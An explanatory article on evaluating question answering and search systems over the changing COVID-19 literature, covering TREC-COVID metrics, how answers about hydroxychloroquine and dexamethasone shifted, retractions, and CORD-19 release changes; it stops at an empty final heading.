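# Evaluating Question Answering When the Evidence Keeps Changing: The COVID-19 Literature and Shifting Answers

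## What does a test of question answering assume, and which assumptions did the pandemic break?

A question answering system returns an answer to a question in ordinary language, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Before testing such a system, researchers normally fix the documents it may search, the questions, and the answers or documents that count as correct. In 2020 several groups set out to test systems this way on the scientific literature about COVID-19. But CORD-19, the public corpus of coronavirus papers that the systems searched, almost quadrupled in size between April and July, and some of the questions that mattered most in July had drawn little research by April.

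### The two steps and their scores

A question answering system traditionally works in two steps, called information retrieval and answer extraction in *Automatic question answering for multiple stakeholders, the epidemic question answering dataset* (Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2022). The system first finds documents relevant to the question. It then searches them for passages that answer the question, and either copies those passages or writes an answer from them. In newer "end-to-end" systems, a single neural network learns both steps together.

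For short factual answers each step has a simple measure, and *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) defines both. Top-k retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains an accepted answer. It limits how well the second step can do, since a system that can only copy text cannot give an answer that was not retrieved. Exact match is the share of questions for which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one, ignoring articles and punctuation. Both measures depend on an answer key, the answers that an evaluation accepts as correct, and some keys accept many more answers than others. Two popular benchmarks, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, accept an average of 1.2 and 13.7 answers per question respectively, so a correct answer in unexpected words can easily score zero on Natural Questions.

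Exact match is useless for scoring answers several paragraphs long. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a current way to score them. Participants wrote up to 400 words in response to each of 105 requests, which were a few sentences long. Assessors graded retrieved passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request they covered. The organisers measured how many "nuggets" (single facts that belong in a good answer) each written answer contained, and checked every sentence against the document it cited. The citation check catches invented claims, but a sentence that faithfully reports a paper passes even if later research has overturned that paper.

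### Building a small test collection

The retrieval step has the older and better-studied test. It uses a test collection, which consists of a set of documents, a set of questions and human judgments about which documents answer which questions. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces the modern form to Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield collections of the 1960s. The second collection held 221 questions and the titles, authors and abstracts of 1,400 scientific papers. Cleverdon's students checked every paper against every question, about 309,000 pairs in all.

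Nobody can judge every article for every question in a large corpus. The last round of TREC-COVID, the 2020 evaluation of search engines on CORD-19, had 191,175 articles and 50 questions, which makes about 9.6 million article-question pairs. In *Searching for scientific evidence in a pandemic*, Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) assumed that an assessor could judge 50 articles for one question in an hour. At that pace, judging every pair would have taken about 191,000 hours. The organisers collected 69,318 judgments over the whole project, less than one percent of the pairs. They chose which documents to judge using a method from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A toy version shows how the method works.

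The organisers begin by writing a topic, a statement of one information need. Each TREC-COVID topic had a query, a question and a longer narrative. For topic 46, the query was "dexamethasone coronavirus", the question was what evidence there is for dexamethasone as a treatment for COVID-19, and the narrative added that the searcher wanted studies of harms as well as benefits, including in specific groups of patients.

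Each system then searches the documents and returns a ranked list for every topic, best guess first. A run is the set of lists one system submits for all topics. Suppose three systems take part. For topic 46, system A ranks documents D1, D2, D3, D4 and D5, in that order. System B's list starts with D4, D1 and D6, and system C's with D3, D4 and D2.

The next step is pooling. The organisers take the top few documents from each run, remove duplicates and send the rest to the assessors. At a depth of three, the toy example has nine places but only five different documents (D1, D2, D3, D4 and D6). D5 is left out because no system ranked it in its top three. Pooling relies on good systems ranking relevant documents near the top, so that the top ranks of many systems together should include most of them. In the first round of TREC-COVID, the organisers pooled one run from each of 56 teams to a depth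 of seven. With 30 topics and no overlap, that would have given 11,760 documents to judge. The actual figure was almost 7,000, which *TREC-COVID* (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020) calls high by TREC standards. A figure that high means the systems' top ranks overlapped relatively little.

Assessors with biomedical training then read each pooled document and judge its relevance. In TREC-COVID, a "relevant" article had to answer the topic's question on its own, a "partially relevant" one answered part of it, and everything else was "not relevant". Each line of a plain file, called the qrels file, records one judgment and contains the topic number, the round of judging, the document's identifier and a 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the assessor marks D1 and D4 relevant, D3 and D6 partially relevant, and D2 not relevant. D5 has no judgment, and most measures treat unjudged documents as not relevant.

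### From judgments to a score

Precision at rank k, or P@k, is the share of the first k documents that are relevant:

P@k = (relevant documents in the first k ranks) / k

TREC-COVID counted partially relevant documents as relevant for this purpose. System A has three documents that count as relevant in its first five ranks, so its P@5 is 3/5, or 0.60. The measure is easy to read, but it ignores the order within the first k ranks, and its maximum depends on the topic. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the example of a topic with only eight relevant documents in the collection, for which even a perfect system scores no more than 0.4 at rank 20.

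Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, takes both the order and the degree of relevance into account. Each document earns a gain, which TREC-COVID set at 2 for relevant and 1 for partially relevant. A discount shrinks the gain further down the list, and the total is then divided by the total for an ideal ranking, with all the relevant documents in the best possible order. In the version that Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, describes as probably the most widely used, with g(r) for the gain at rank r and g\*(r) for the gain at the same rank of the ideal list:

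NDCG@k = [sum of g(r) / log₂(r + 1) for r = 1 to k] / [sum of g\*(r) / log₂(r + 1) for r = 1 to k]

For system A the upper sum works out as follows.

| Rank | Document | Judgment | Gain | log₂(rank + 1) | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | relevant | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | D2 | not relevant | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | D3 | partially relevant | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | D4 | relevant | 2 | 2.32 | 0.86 |
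| 5 | D5 | none | 0 | 2.58 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | | 3.36 |

The ideal list would rank D1 and D4 first, then D3 and D6, for gains of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Its total is 2.00 + 1.26 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 4.19, so System A's NDCG@5 is 3.36 / 4.19, or 0.80. The Stanford textbook uses a steeper gain, 2^(relevance grade) − 1, which would give the same ranking a score of 0.82, so two NDCG scores are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

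Average precision rewards a system for finding all the relevant documents, and for finding them early. It takes the precision at every rank where a relevant document appears, adds these values up and divides by R, the number of known relevant documents for the topic:

AP = (1/R) × [sum of P@r over the ranks r that hold a relevant document]

System A has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 4 but misses D6, so its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or about 0.60. Mean average precision (MAP) averages this figure over all topics.

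D5 shows how much the scores depend on the judgments. If an assessor later read D5 and found it fully relevant, system A's P@5 would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Its NDCG would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81, because the ideal ranking would improve as well. A system that had missed D5 would see its NDCG@5 fall, although its ranking had not changed.

### What the method holds fixed

In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees explains that this way of testing assumes that the documents, the questions and what the searcher wants from each question stay fixed. Reusing one set of judgments, or one answer key, also assumes that the correct answer stays fixed.

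These assumptions do little harm when the collection is an archive of old newspaper articles, as most TREC collections were in the 1990s. They also bring a large benefit, because a team can download a shared collection, run its own system and compare the result with figures others published years earlier. But Voorhees warns that directly comparing scores from different collections is invalid, even when one is a subset of the other.

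Long before 2020, critics of the method objected that people disagree about relevance and that a static set of judgments cannot reflect a user's changing needs. Voorhees replies that the method is meant to compare systems, so disagreement matters only if it changes which system scores higher. She tested whether it does by using three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics. The scores varied with the assessor, but the order of the systems stayed much the same.

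That answers the complaint about disagreement well, but it is a weaker answer where the evidence itself has changed. Disagreement between assessors over borderline papers tends to raise or lower all systems' scores together. But when a new trial reverses an answer, only the systems that still give the old answer score lower, so the ranking may well change.

### What changed in 2020

The pandemic broke the assumption that a test's questions stay fixed. The TREC-COVID organisers knew from the start that their subject would change, and Roberts and colleagues name three aspects of that change. The first was information needs, as familiar topics took on new aspects and new topics appeared. The evaluation started with 30 topics and added five per round. Dexamethasone, school reopening and mRNA vaccines came in only with the last five.

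Knowledge was also changing as new papers came out rapidly and existing ones were edited. A new paper enlarges the set of documents and may also change the correct answer, so two assumptions failed together. Roberts and colleagues expected the best search strategy to change as a result. Early in a pandemic, a system has to find scattered bits of information, while later it may have to filter out outdated early work.

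The remaining aspect they identify is the mix of sources. Biomedical test collections had traditionally held peer-reviewed articles, but in a pandemic the most up-to-date information may be in a preprint, a paper posted before review. Preprints made the other problems worse. Their content can change dramatically between versions, as Voorhees and colleagues note, so a judgment of the first version may not hold for the second.

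Tests of document search depend less on a fixed correct answer than tests of question answering do, because a relevance judgment records only that a paper answers the question, whatever the answer is. A study that found a benefit from hydroxychloroquine and one that found none could both count as relevant to the topic on that drug. Even so, some assessors told the organisers that they might have judged earlier papers differently after what they had since learned. The organisers did not revise judgments for that reason, and they advise interpreting each one in light of when it was made.

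The usual timetable was also too slow. A standard TREC evaluation gives participants two to six months to submit results, and judging then takes one to three months. At its slowest, that schedule would have produced scores in January 2021 for topics released in mid-April 2020. The TREC-COVID organisers planned rounds only two to three weeks apart, each with a newer snapshot of CORD-19. Teams in the first round had eight days to submit their runs after receiving the topics. Later rounds slipped somewhat, with topics released 19 to 31 days apart, but all five submission deadlines fell within four months.

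Time limited how many documents could be judged, according to Roberts and colleagues, so the judgment pools had to be shallow. After the first round, eight of the 30 topics had more than a third of their judged documents marked relevant. Voorhees and colleagues consider a share that high strong evidence that many relevant documents have not been found.

Three evaluations tried to work under these conditions, each on a different part of the problem. TREC-COVID, which NIST organised with four partner institutions, tested document search. From its second round, it scored systems only on documents that nobody had yet judged for the topic (residual collection scoring). EPIC-QA, part of the 2020 Text Analysis Conference, tested the answers themselves by having systems return passages for questions from experts and from the general public. The BioASQ Synergy task took questions that had no settled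 answer yet and kept them open from round to round until there was enough evidence to answer them. *BioASQ Synergy* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024) presents the task as a dialogue between question answering systems and biomedical experts.

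## In what ways can the correct answer to a question change?

TREC-COVID, EPIC-QA and BioASQ Synergy all ran while the answers to some of their questions were changing. An overtaken answer is one that the evidence supported at one date but no longer supports at a later one. Depending on why the answer changed, an evaluator may have to change the answer key, drop the question, add a condition to it or judge some documents again. Answers about hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that many doctors tried against COVID-19 in early 2020, changed several times within three months.

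### Changes in the world

Some answers change because the thing they describe has changed. At the start of 2020, the answer to "Which COVID-19 vaccines have regulators authorised?" was "none". By the end of the year, regulators in several countries had authorised at least one. *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)* (Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that began in April 2020 and recruited only unvaccinated people. Vaccination spread during the trial, and the researchers had to stop following each participant who received a first dose.

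The legal status of hydroxychloroquine changed on known dates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use against COVID-19 on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorisation on 15 June. The correct answer to whether the drug had a current emergency authorisation was therefore "no" on 27 March, "yes" on 28 March and "no" again on 16 June.

When a regulator's decision changes the correct answer, the evaluator keeps both the old and new answers in the key, each with the dates when it holds, and puts an as-of date in the question. The evaluator judges the answer by the evidence available on that date. The dates for the key are easy to find because regulators publish when each decision takes effect.

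Whether an answer changes can depend on how the question is worded. The FDA's March letter, *Request for Emergency Use Authorization* (2020), limited emergency use of hydroxychloroquine to hospitalised adults and adolescents who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. The FDA also warned, in a set of questions and answers, that emergency authorisation is not the same as approval. It had already approved the drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, but not for COVID-19. Throughout those months, the answer to "Has the FDA approved hydroxychloroquine?" was therefore "yes", and the answer to "Has the FDA approved it for COVID-19?" was "no". Only the answer to the question about emergency authorisation changed. Even after the FDA revoked the authorisation, patients already taking the stockpiled drug could continue if their physician thought it necessary.

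### An overturned finding

Whether hydroxychloroquine helps patients is a different sort of question, because the evidence changed between March and June but the drug's effect did not. US law lets the FDA authorise a product in an emergency if it is "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In March the agency had laboratory studies in which the drug acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a French study of 20 treated patients whose viral load had fallen. The FDA described the clinical data as anecdotal.

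In June the FDA (2020) concluded that it was "no longer reasonable to believe" that hydroxychloroquine may be effective. One new trial had randomly assigned 150 hospitalised patients to the drug or standard care, and the virus cleared at about the same rate in both groups. The other important trial was RECOVERY, which tested several COVID-19 treatments at 176 British hospitals. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) report that 421 of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days (27.0%), compared with 790 of the 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The rate ratio, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the usual-care group, was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). Because that interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the drug increased deaths, but the interval is consistent with a reduction in deaths of at most about 3%.

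The FDA had also changed its reading of the old evidence. The case for the drug in March rested partly on the high concentrations it reaches in lung tissue. When the agency's pharmacologists reviewed those studies, they decided that the relevant measure was the concentration of free drug outside the cells, which at the authorised doses was far below the level that had worked in the laboratory. A dose large enough to reach that level would have been too toxic. Most of the many published papers that had predicted an antiviral effect relied on the same publication, which had this flaw. An evaluator who revises the answer key only when a new trial appears would miss this kind of change.

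When later evidence overturns a finding, the evaluator has to change the answer key and record when the change happened. Storing the conclusion in the key is safer than storing the exact figures. In the preliminary RECOVERY results that the FDA used in June, 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 23.5% of those not given it. Both percentages were higher in the full report in October, but the conclusion was the same.

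### True, or justified at the time?

The evaluator also has to decide how to grade answers given before the change. One standard counts an answer as correct if it is true, which in practice means it agrees with the best evidence available now. The other counts an answer as correct if the evidence at its as-of date justified it. Suppose three systems answered the question "Does hydroxychloroquine reduce deaths among patients in hospital with COVID-19?" on 1 April 2020.

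| Answer given on 1 April 2020 | Mark by the evidence available now | Mark by the evidence of 1 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| It might, but no large trial has reported yet. | wrong | right |
| No, it does not. | right | wrong |
| Yes, it does. | wrong | wrong |

The first two answers get opposite marks under the two standards. "No, it does not" turned out to be true, but in April it could only have been a guess, because no large enough trial had reported its results. An answer key written in 2021 would reward that guess and penalise the accurate description of the evidence. The third answer is wrong under both standards. The early clinical reports that the FDA relied on described less virus and some clinical improvement, but nobody had shown that the drug prevented deaths.

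Someone who asks about a treatment today needs the answer best supported by current evidence. But if a test limits its systems to papers published by April, it is better to mark their answers against those papers, because marking them against trial results published in June would be unfair.

Even when an answer is judged by the evidence available at the time, the strength of its claim matters. On 11 April 2020 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients only within a clinical trial, and rated the evidence for it as "very low". There was good support at that time for testing the drug but much weaker support for prescribing it routinely, even though some countries' guidelines recommended the drug.

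### An open question gets an answer with conditions

In May 2020, the best answer to "Does the steroid dexamethasone reduce deaths from COVID-19?" was that nobody knew, so there was no settled finding to overturn. The World Health Organization (WHO) had advised clinicians in March not to give steroids routinely for viral pneumonia outside clinical trials (*Clinical management of severe acute respiratory infection (SARI)*, 2020). Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases, and in some published groups of patients as many as half received them. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) attribute the uncertainty to a lack of reliable evidence from large randomised trials.

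The RECOVERY investigators announced their preliminary result on 16 June, and UK hospitals adopted dexamethasone the same day. The trial had assigned 2,104 patients to 6 mg of the drug a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care. Overall, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the usual-care group. But the effect depended heavily on how much breathing support patients needed when they entered the trial.

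| Breathing support at entry | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

The dexamethasone group was slightly older by chance, so the researchers adjusted for age. The adjusted reduction in deaths was 12.3 percentage points for patients on ventilators and 4.2 points for those on oxygen. They had planned the comparison by breathing support in advance, which makes it more trustworthy than one found by searching the data afterwards. A bare "yes" matches the overall average but is misleading for the 24% of patients who needed no oxygen, among whom Horby and colleagues found no benefit and could not rule out harm.

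Before 16 June, an evaluator could have left the question out of the scoring or accepted only answers that called the effect unknown. After that date, the answer key needs a new answer and the question needs a condition, such as "in patients on a ventilator". Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the question general and make each group of patients a separate nugget, so that "yes" alone earns only partial credit. This is harder for the systems, but it tests whether they mention the patients who should not get the drug.

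The answer later needed a second condition, the dose. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that in May 2022 the trial's independent monitoring committee stopped a comparison of higher doses for patients on simple oxygen or no oxygen. Of the 659 patients on higher doses, 123 had died (19%), compared with 75 of the 613 on usual care (12%), which already included low-dose steroids. The 2020 result for 6 mg still stood, but an answer key that accepted "steroids help patients on oxygen" was now too broad, and the evaluator would have to add the dose.

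### Withdrawn papers

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine based on hospital records from the company Surgisphere. Schilling and colleagues describe its central finding as a false claim of lethal heart toxicity. When other researchers questioned the data, Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset. On 5 June three of the four authors withdrew the paper. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could no longer vouch for the data.

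The fourth author, Sapan Desai, was the company's founder. He was also an author of *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (2020), a study of heart drugs that reported data from 169 hospitals on three continents. Its authors had retracted it a day earlier, explaining in *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) that not all of them had been given access to the raw data.

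A retraction removes support for an answer without supporting the opposite answer. After the *Lancet* paper was retracted, it was no longer evidence that hydroxychloroquine kills patients, but the retraction did not show that the drug was safe. The FDA handled this well. Its reviewers had assessed the paper before the retraction, but the agency left it out of the June memorandum and based its conclusion on the remaining evidence.

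An evaluator can do the same by finding every answer in the key that cites the withdrawn paper and checking whether other evidence supports that answer. "Hydroxychloroquine does not reduce deaths in hospital patients" passes because the RECOVERY trial supports it. If nothing else supports an answer, the evaluator has to remove it, and may have to drop the question until better evidence appears.

When a paper is retracted, it needs a new judgment in a test collection, and papers that used it may need one too. In *Correction*, Izcovich, Ragusa and colleagues (2022) had to explain why their systematic review of risk factors for severe COVID-19 included an article that had been retracted before they submitted the review. Deleting the retracted article from a corpus would leave its data in the review.

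A preprint may also need to be judged again after it is revised. An April 2020 preprint about ivermectin, a drug for parasites, also used Surgisphere's data. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the preprint's death rate for treated patients rose from 0.7% to 1.4% in a new version that compared matched patients.

Retraction notices can come far too late for evaluators to rely on them when deciding when to update a key, as the French study of hydroxychloroquine shows. *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020) was published in March 2020, and the FDA relied on it that month. ISAC, the society that co-owns the journal, announced in *Gautret et al investigation* (2020) that an independent review was complete by 15 July. But the *Retraction notice to "Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin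 as a treatment of COVID-19"* (2024) did not appear until 26 December 2024, four and a half years after RECOVERY had changed the answer. The journal's reasons included doubts about ethical approval, patients' consent and the comparability of the two groups. Five of the study's authors dispute the retraction.

### Advice that moves as studies accumulate

Official advice can change even when no single finding has been overturned. The WHO (2020) treatment guideline is a "living" guideline, which its panel revises as trial results come in. In the first version, the panel strongly recommended steroids for severe and critical COVID-19 and weakly recommended against them for milder cases. In a later version, it kept both recommendations and added a weak one against remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for hospital patients, after results from WHO's Solidarity trial were posted on 15 October 2020.

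An earlier trial had found that remdesivir shortened the time to recovery, and Horby and colleagues still cited that result in February 2021. This is consistent with WHO's weak recommendation against the drug, because a guideline panel can decide against recommending a drug that shortens recovery. "Does remdesivir shorten recovery?" and "Does WHO recommend remdesivir?" therefore need separate entries in the answer key. The second entry should also record the strength of the recommendation, since a weak recommendation against a drug is not a ban.

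Different bodies also revise their advice on different days. On 3 June 2020, the Johns Hopkins guide to antibiotics noted that there were no high-quality data for or against hydroxychloroquine. On 11 June, the US National Institutes of Health recommended against it outside clinical trials, but the FDA's emergency authorisation remained in force for another four days. A question about "the official US position" on 12 June therefore had no single correct answer. The evaluator has to name the organisation and the date in the question. The answer key is then as easy to maintain as one for drug authorisations, because the organisation's own document gives the answer.

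### When experts disagree about whether the answer has changed

By mid-2020, the evidence was clear that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. It is less clear whether the drug prevents COVID-19 in healthy people. In the COPCOV trial, Schilling and colleagues gave 4,652 adults in 11 countries hydroxychloroquine, the related drug chloroquine, or a placebo for three months. Symptomatic COVID-19 developed in 240 of the 2,320 people on the drugs (10.3%) and 284 of the 2,332 on placebo (12.2%), or about one fewer case for every 55 people treated. The risk ratio was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.00, so the result is at the edge of statistical significance.

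The researchers then pooled their trial with earlier ones in which people took the drug before exposure. The pooled risk ratio was 0.80 (interval 0.71 to 0.91), which they interpret as moderate protection. Guidelines still recommended against the drug for prevention. The researchers believe others had wrongly applied the negative results from patients with severe disease to every stage of infection.

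That criticism is fair, because a drug that fails in late disease may still work before or soon after infection. But their own evidence has weaknesses. They had planned to recruit 40,000 people, and after long delays they changed the main outcome to include infections detected by antibody tests, which are less accurate than the usual swab tests. They also found almost no difference in infections without symptoms. The pooled result is better evidence than the single trial, but it is not strong enough for an answer key to list "yes" as the correct answer.

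A workable rule is to treat a question as disputed when good randomised evidence and the main guidelines support different answers. Under that rule, hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for hospital patients stays in the answer key with the answer "no", and hydroxychloroquine for prevention counts as disputed. If one expert's dissent were enough to make a question disputed, hardly any question would have an answer. Counting papers would not settle whether a question is disputed either, because a few trials can dominate the evidence. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 28 trials of treatment, but two of them, RECOVERY and Solidarity, dominated the result for hydroxychloroquine.

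An evaluator can replace the disputed question "Does hydroxychloroquine prevent COVID-19?" with one about what a named guideline recommended on a given date, which has a definite answer. To keep the original question, the evaluator would have to require answers to state both the pooled trial result and the guidelines' contrary advice, and not give full credit for a bare "yes" or "no."

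## How did the CORD-19 corpus change from one release to the next?

To grade answers against the evidence available on a given date, an evaluator has to know which papers a system could search then. TREC-COVID, EPIC-QA and BioASQ Synergy (until it moved to PubMed) took their scientific papers from CORD-19, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset. New releases came out weekly at first and later as often as daily. Each was generally larger than the last, but a release could also drop some papers, give others new identifiers, or change the text of papers that remained.

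### What went into the corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, built CORD-19 with the White House science office, the US National Library of Medicine, Microsoft Research, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the data science site Kaggle. A centre at Georgetown University coordinated the work. *CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) dates the first release to 16 March 2020 and reports that it contained about 28,000 papers. AIhub's launch notice, *COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19) now available for researchers* (2020), reports more than 29,000.

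Most of the papers came from PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles. The institute added preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, papers that the WHO had picked by hand, and articles that Elsevier and Springer Nature supplied from their back catalogues. A paper from PubMed Central or the preprint servers qualified if its title, abstract or full text contained at least one of eight terms: "COVID-19", "Coronavirus", "Corona virus", "2019-nCoV", "SARS-CoV", "MERS-CoV", and the full names of the diseases SARS and MERS. A 2010 paper on hospital ventilation that mentioned severe acute respiratory syndrome in passing would therefore have qualified.

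CORD-19 held few papers in Chinese, even from the first weeks of the epidemic. It also left out government publications, white papers and technical reports, so it did not include the FDA's letters on hydroxychloroquine. A system limited to CORD-19 could find the agency's revocation of the drug's authorisation only in a research paper that mentioned it.

The evaluations used these snapshots, all from 2020:

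| Release | Used in | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | TREC-COVID, round 1 | 51,103 |
| 1 May | TREC-COVID, round 2 | 59,851 |
| 19 May | TREC-COVID, round 3 | 128,492 |
| 19 June | TREC-COVID, round 4 | 157,817 |
| 19 June | EPIC-QA, first collection | 129,069 |
| 16 July | TREC-COVID, round 5 | 191,175 |
| 22 October | EPIC-QA, second collection | 236,035 |

The last update to CORD-19 came in June 2022, according to *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024). The National Library of Medicine's *INFORMATION & RESOURCES* page lists 1,056,977 distinct articles as of 19 July 2022, about 38 times as many as in the first release.

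Some of these counts conflict. Roberts and colleagues give 51,103 articles for the first snapshot in their table but 47,000 in their running text. The two figures for 19 June differ by 28,748, and Goodwin and colleagues do not explain their lower number. It may be lower because EPIC-QA needed documents that could be divided into paragraphs and sentences, which would rule out records with a title but no text. The date alone therefore does not identify which documents an evaluation used.

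The article counts in the table also grew faster than the evidence did. Between 1 and 19 May the corpus gained 68,641 articles, but Roberts and colleagues estimated that several hundred new COVID-19 papers appeared each day. Even 1,000 a day would account for only 18,000 of the added articles. Most of the others were probably older papers, or papers from sources the institute had not used before. Lo and colleagues mention PubMed, the library's much larger index of biomedical articles, as a source added later.

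The mix of subjects changed too. In April 2020, virology made up 42% of the papers that the institute had classified by field, and much of the corpus was older work on other coronaviruses. By the time Roberts and colleagues described the corpus, virology had fallen to about a quarter, and most of the papers were published in 2020 and were about COVID-19.

### Turning records into papers

The sources often sent the same paper more than once. In April 2020 the institute reduced about 73,000 records to about 51,000 papers by merging duplicates and removing items such as tables of contents.

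To find duplicates, the CORD-19 software compared DOIs (permanent codes that publishers assign), PubMed Central numbers and PubMed numbers. No single identifier covered every record. For the first release, the Allen Institute for AI's *CORD-19 Dataset* notes list 27,337 records with a PubMed Central number and 26,357 with a DOI. The software merged two records if they shared at least one identifier and disagreed on none. Later versions also compared arXiv numbers and titles.

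If records A and B have the same DOI, PubMed Central number and PubMed number, CORD-19 merges them into one paper. If record C then arrives with the same DOI but a different PubMed number, it enters the corpus as a separate paper, even though the shared DOI suggests it is the same one. Lo and colleagues chose this cautious rule because keeping a few duplicates does less harm than losing a paper that may be unique. The rule is sensible for a library, but in a search test it means a system can fill two of its top ranks with the same paper.

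Errors in the sources caused other problems. In its GitHub notes, the Allen Institute for AI (2020) describes a paper that occupied two rows of the corpus's main file under one identifier. Elsevier and PubMed Central had both supplied it, with different publication dates and PubMed Central numbers. The institute left both rows in place because combining them would have changed the file's format and broken other people's programs. In another case, two Elsevier papers with different DOIs led to the same PDF. The numbers of rows, identifiers and PDFs in a release can therefore all differ.

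The institute kept a preprint and its published version as separate papers because their content can differ. A search system may therefore return both, and Roberts and colleagues say that search researchers may need to remove more duplicates themselves.

### Extracting the text

The institute could redistribute full text only where copyright allowed, and most of that text was in PDFs, which preserve the look of a page but not its structure. The program GROBID converted each PDF into structured text, and other software divided it into sections and paragraphs and linked citations to the reference list. Papers from PubMed Central often came as XML as well, which already marks sections and paragraphs, so the institute processed those files separately.

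In April 2020, almost 80% of papers had text from a PDF and about 38% had text from XML. Nearly all the papers with XML text also had PDF text, so about a fifth of the corpus had only a title and, in many cases, an abstract. More than 90% of PDFs were converted successfully, but the Allen Institute for AI warns that the extracted titles and authors can be wrong, figures are missing, and only some tables are usable. Trial results often appear in tables and figures, so a system could have the right paper but lack the numbers needed to answer the question.

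Full-text coverage also grew between releases. The first release had full text for about 13,000 papers, less than half of the total, while the release of 17 April had it for more than 41,000 out of 52,000. The same search engine could have missed an old paper in March but found it in April because the paper's full text had been added.

### Eighteen days in May

Every paper received a short code, the CORD UID, which was supposed to stay the same from release to release. For each new release, the software compared each paper's other identifiers with those in the previous release and kept the old code if it found a match. TREC-COVID relied on this code to identify papers in both the runs and the relevance judgments.

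Roberts and colleagues report that the method generally worked well, but faults in the automated process broke the link for some papers. The worst case they describe came between the releases of 1 and 19 May, when the institute made many changes to the corpus. About 7,000 articles from the first release were missing from the second, and assessors had already judged about 600 of them. But about 2,000 of the 7,000 were still in the corpus under a new code.

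| | Articles |
|---|---|
| Release of 1 May | 59,851 |
| Codes missing on 19 May | about 7,000 |
| Missing because the article had a new code | about 2,000 |
| Missing because the article had gone | about 5,000 |
| Codes present in both releases | about 52,900 |
| Codes that first appeared on 19 May | about 75,600 |
| Release of 19 May | 128,492 |

The corpus more than doubled, but it lost about 12% of its old codes, and almost 60% of the codes in the new release were not in the old one. A program that compared the two lists would have counted each renamed article as both a loss and a gain. If the judged articles had new codes as often as the rest, about 170 of the 600 were still available to search. The other 430 or so were gone, so their judgments no longer matched any document.

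Renaming also revealed that the institute and NIST disagreed about what counts as one paper. A preprint could receive a new code when a journal published it and it appeared in PubMed Central. The institute's policy treats the two versions as different documents. In its *Round 4 Task Definition*, NIST treats them as the same work, which should not count again under a new code if assessors have already judged it. NIST's view suits the scoring of search engines, which should get no credit for returning a known paper, but the institute's policy is safer for checking an answer.

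The TREC-COVID organisers published files that matched papers' old codes to their new ones, but the matches generally came too late for the teams. In round 4, according to NIST, almost all runs contained papers that assessors had already judged under other codes, and NIST had to remove those papers before scoring.

### Why papers vanish and texts change

The organisers had expected the corpus only to grow. In May, NIST's *Round 3 Task Definition* still said that the document sets for later rounds would be supersets of the earlier ones, with no documents removed. The round 4 guidelines changed this to "largely (but not strictly)" supersets.

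A paper could leave the corpus because its source no longer offered it, for instance after the authors withdrew a preprint. It could also leave because it no longer met the institute's rules for inclusion, even if the paper itself had not changed. Roberts and colleagues attribute the May 2020 losses to changes in CORD-19, so most of those losses are probably weak evidence about the quality of the missing research.

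A paper's text could change while its code stayed the same, because the code identifies a paper, not a particular file. Preprint servers let authors post a revised manuscript under the same DOI, and the software would match it to the old record. The institute could also obtain a better copy of a paper or improve the program that extracted its text. When several records described one paper, the software took its main details from the record with attached files and the most permissive licence, so a new record from another source could replace the old details.

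Researchers can detect some of these changes from the main file, which lists a hash for each PDF. The hash is a code computed from the file's contents, so a different hash means a different file. The XML texts are named only by their PubMed Central number, which stays the same after a revision. The TREC-COVID organisers required assessors to judge a paper again if its content had changed.

### Retracted papers

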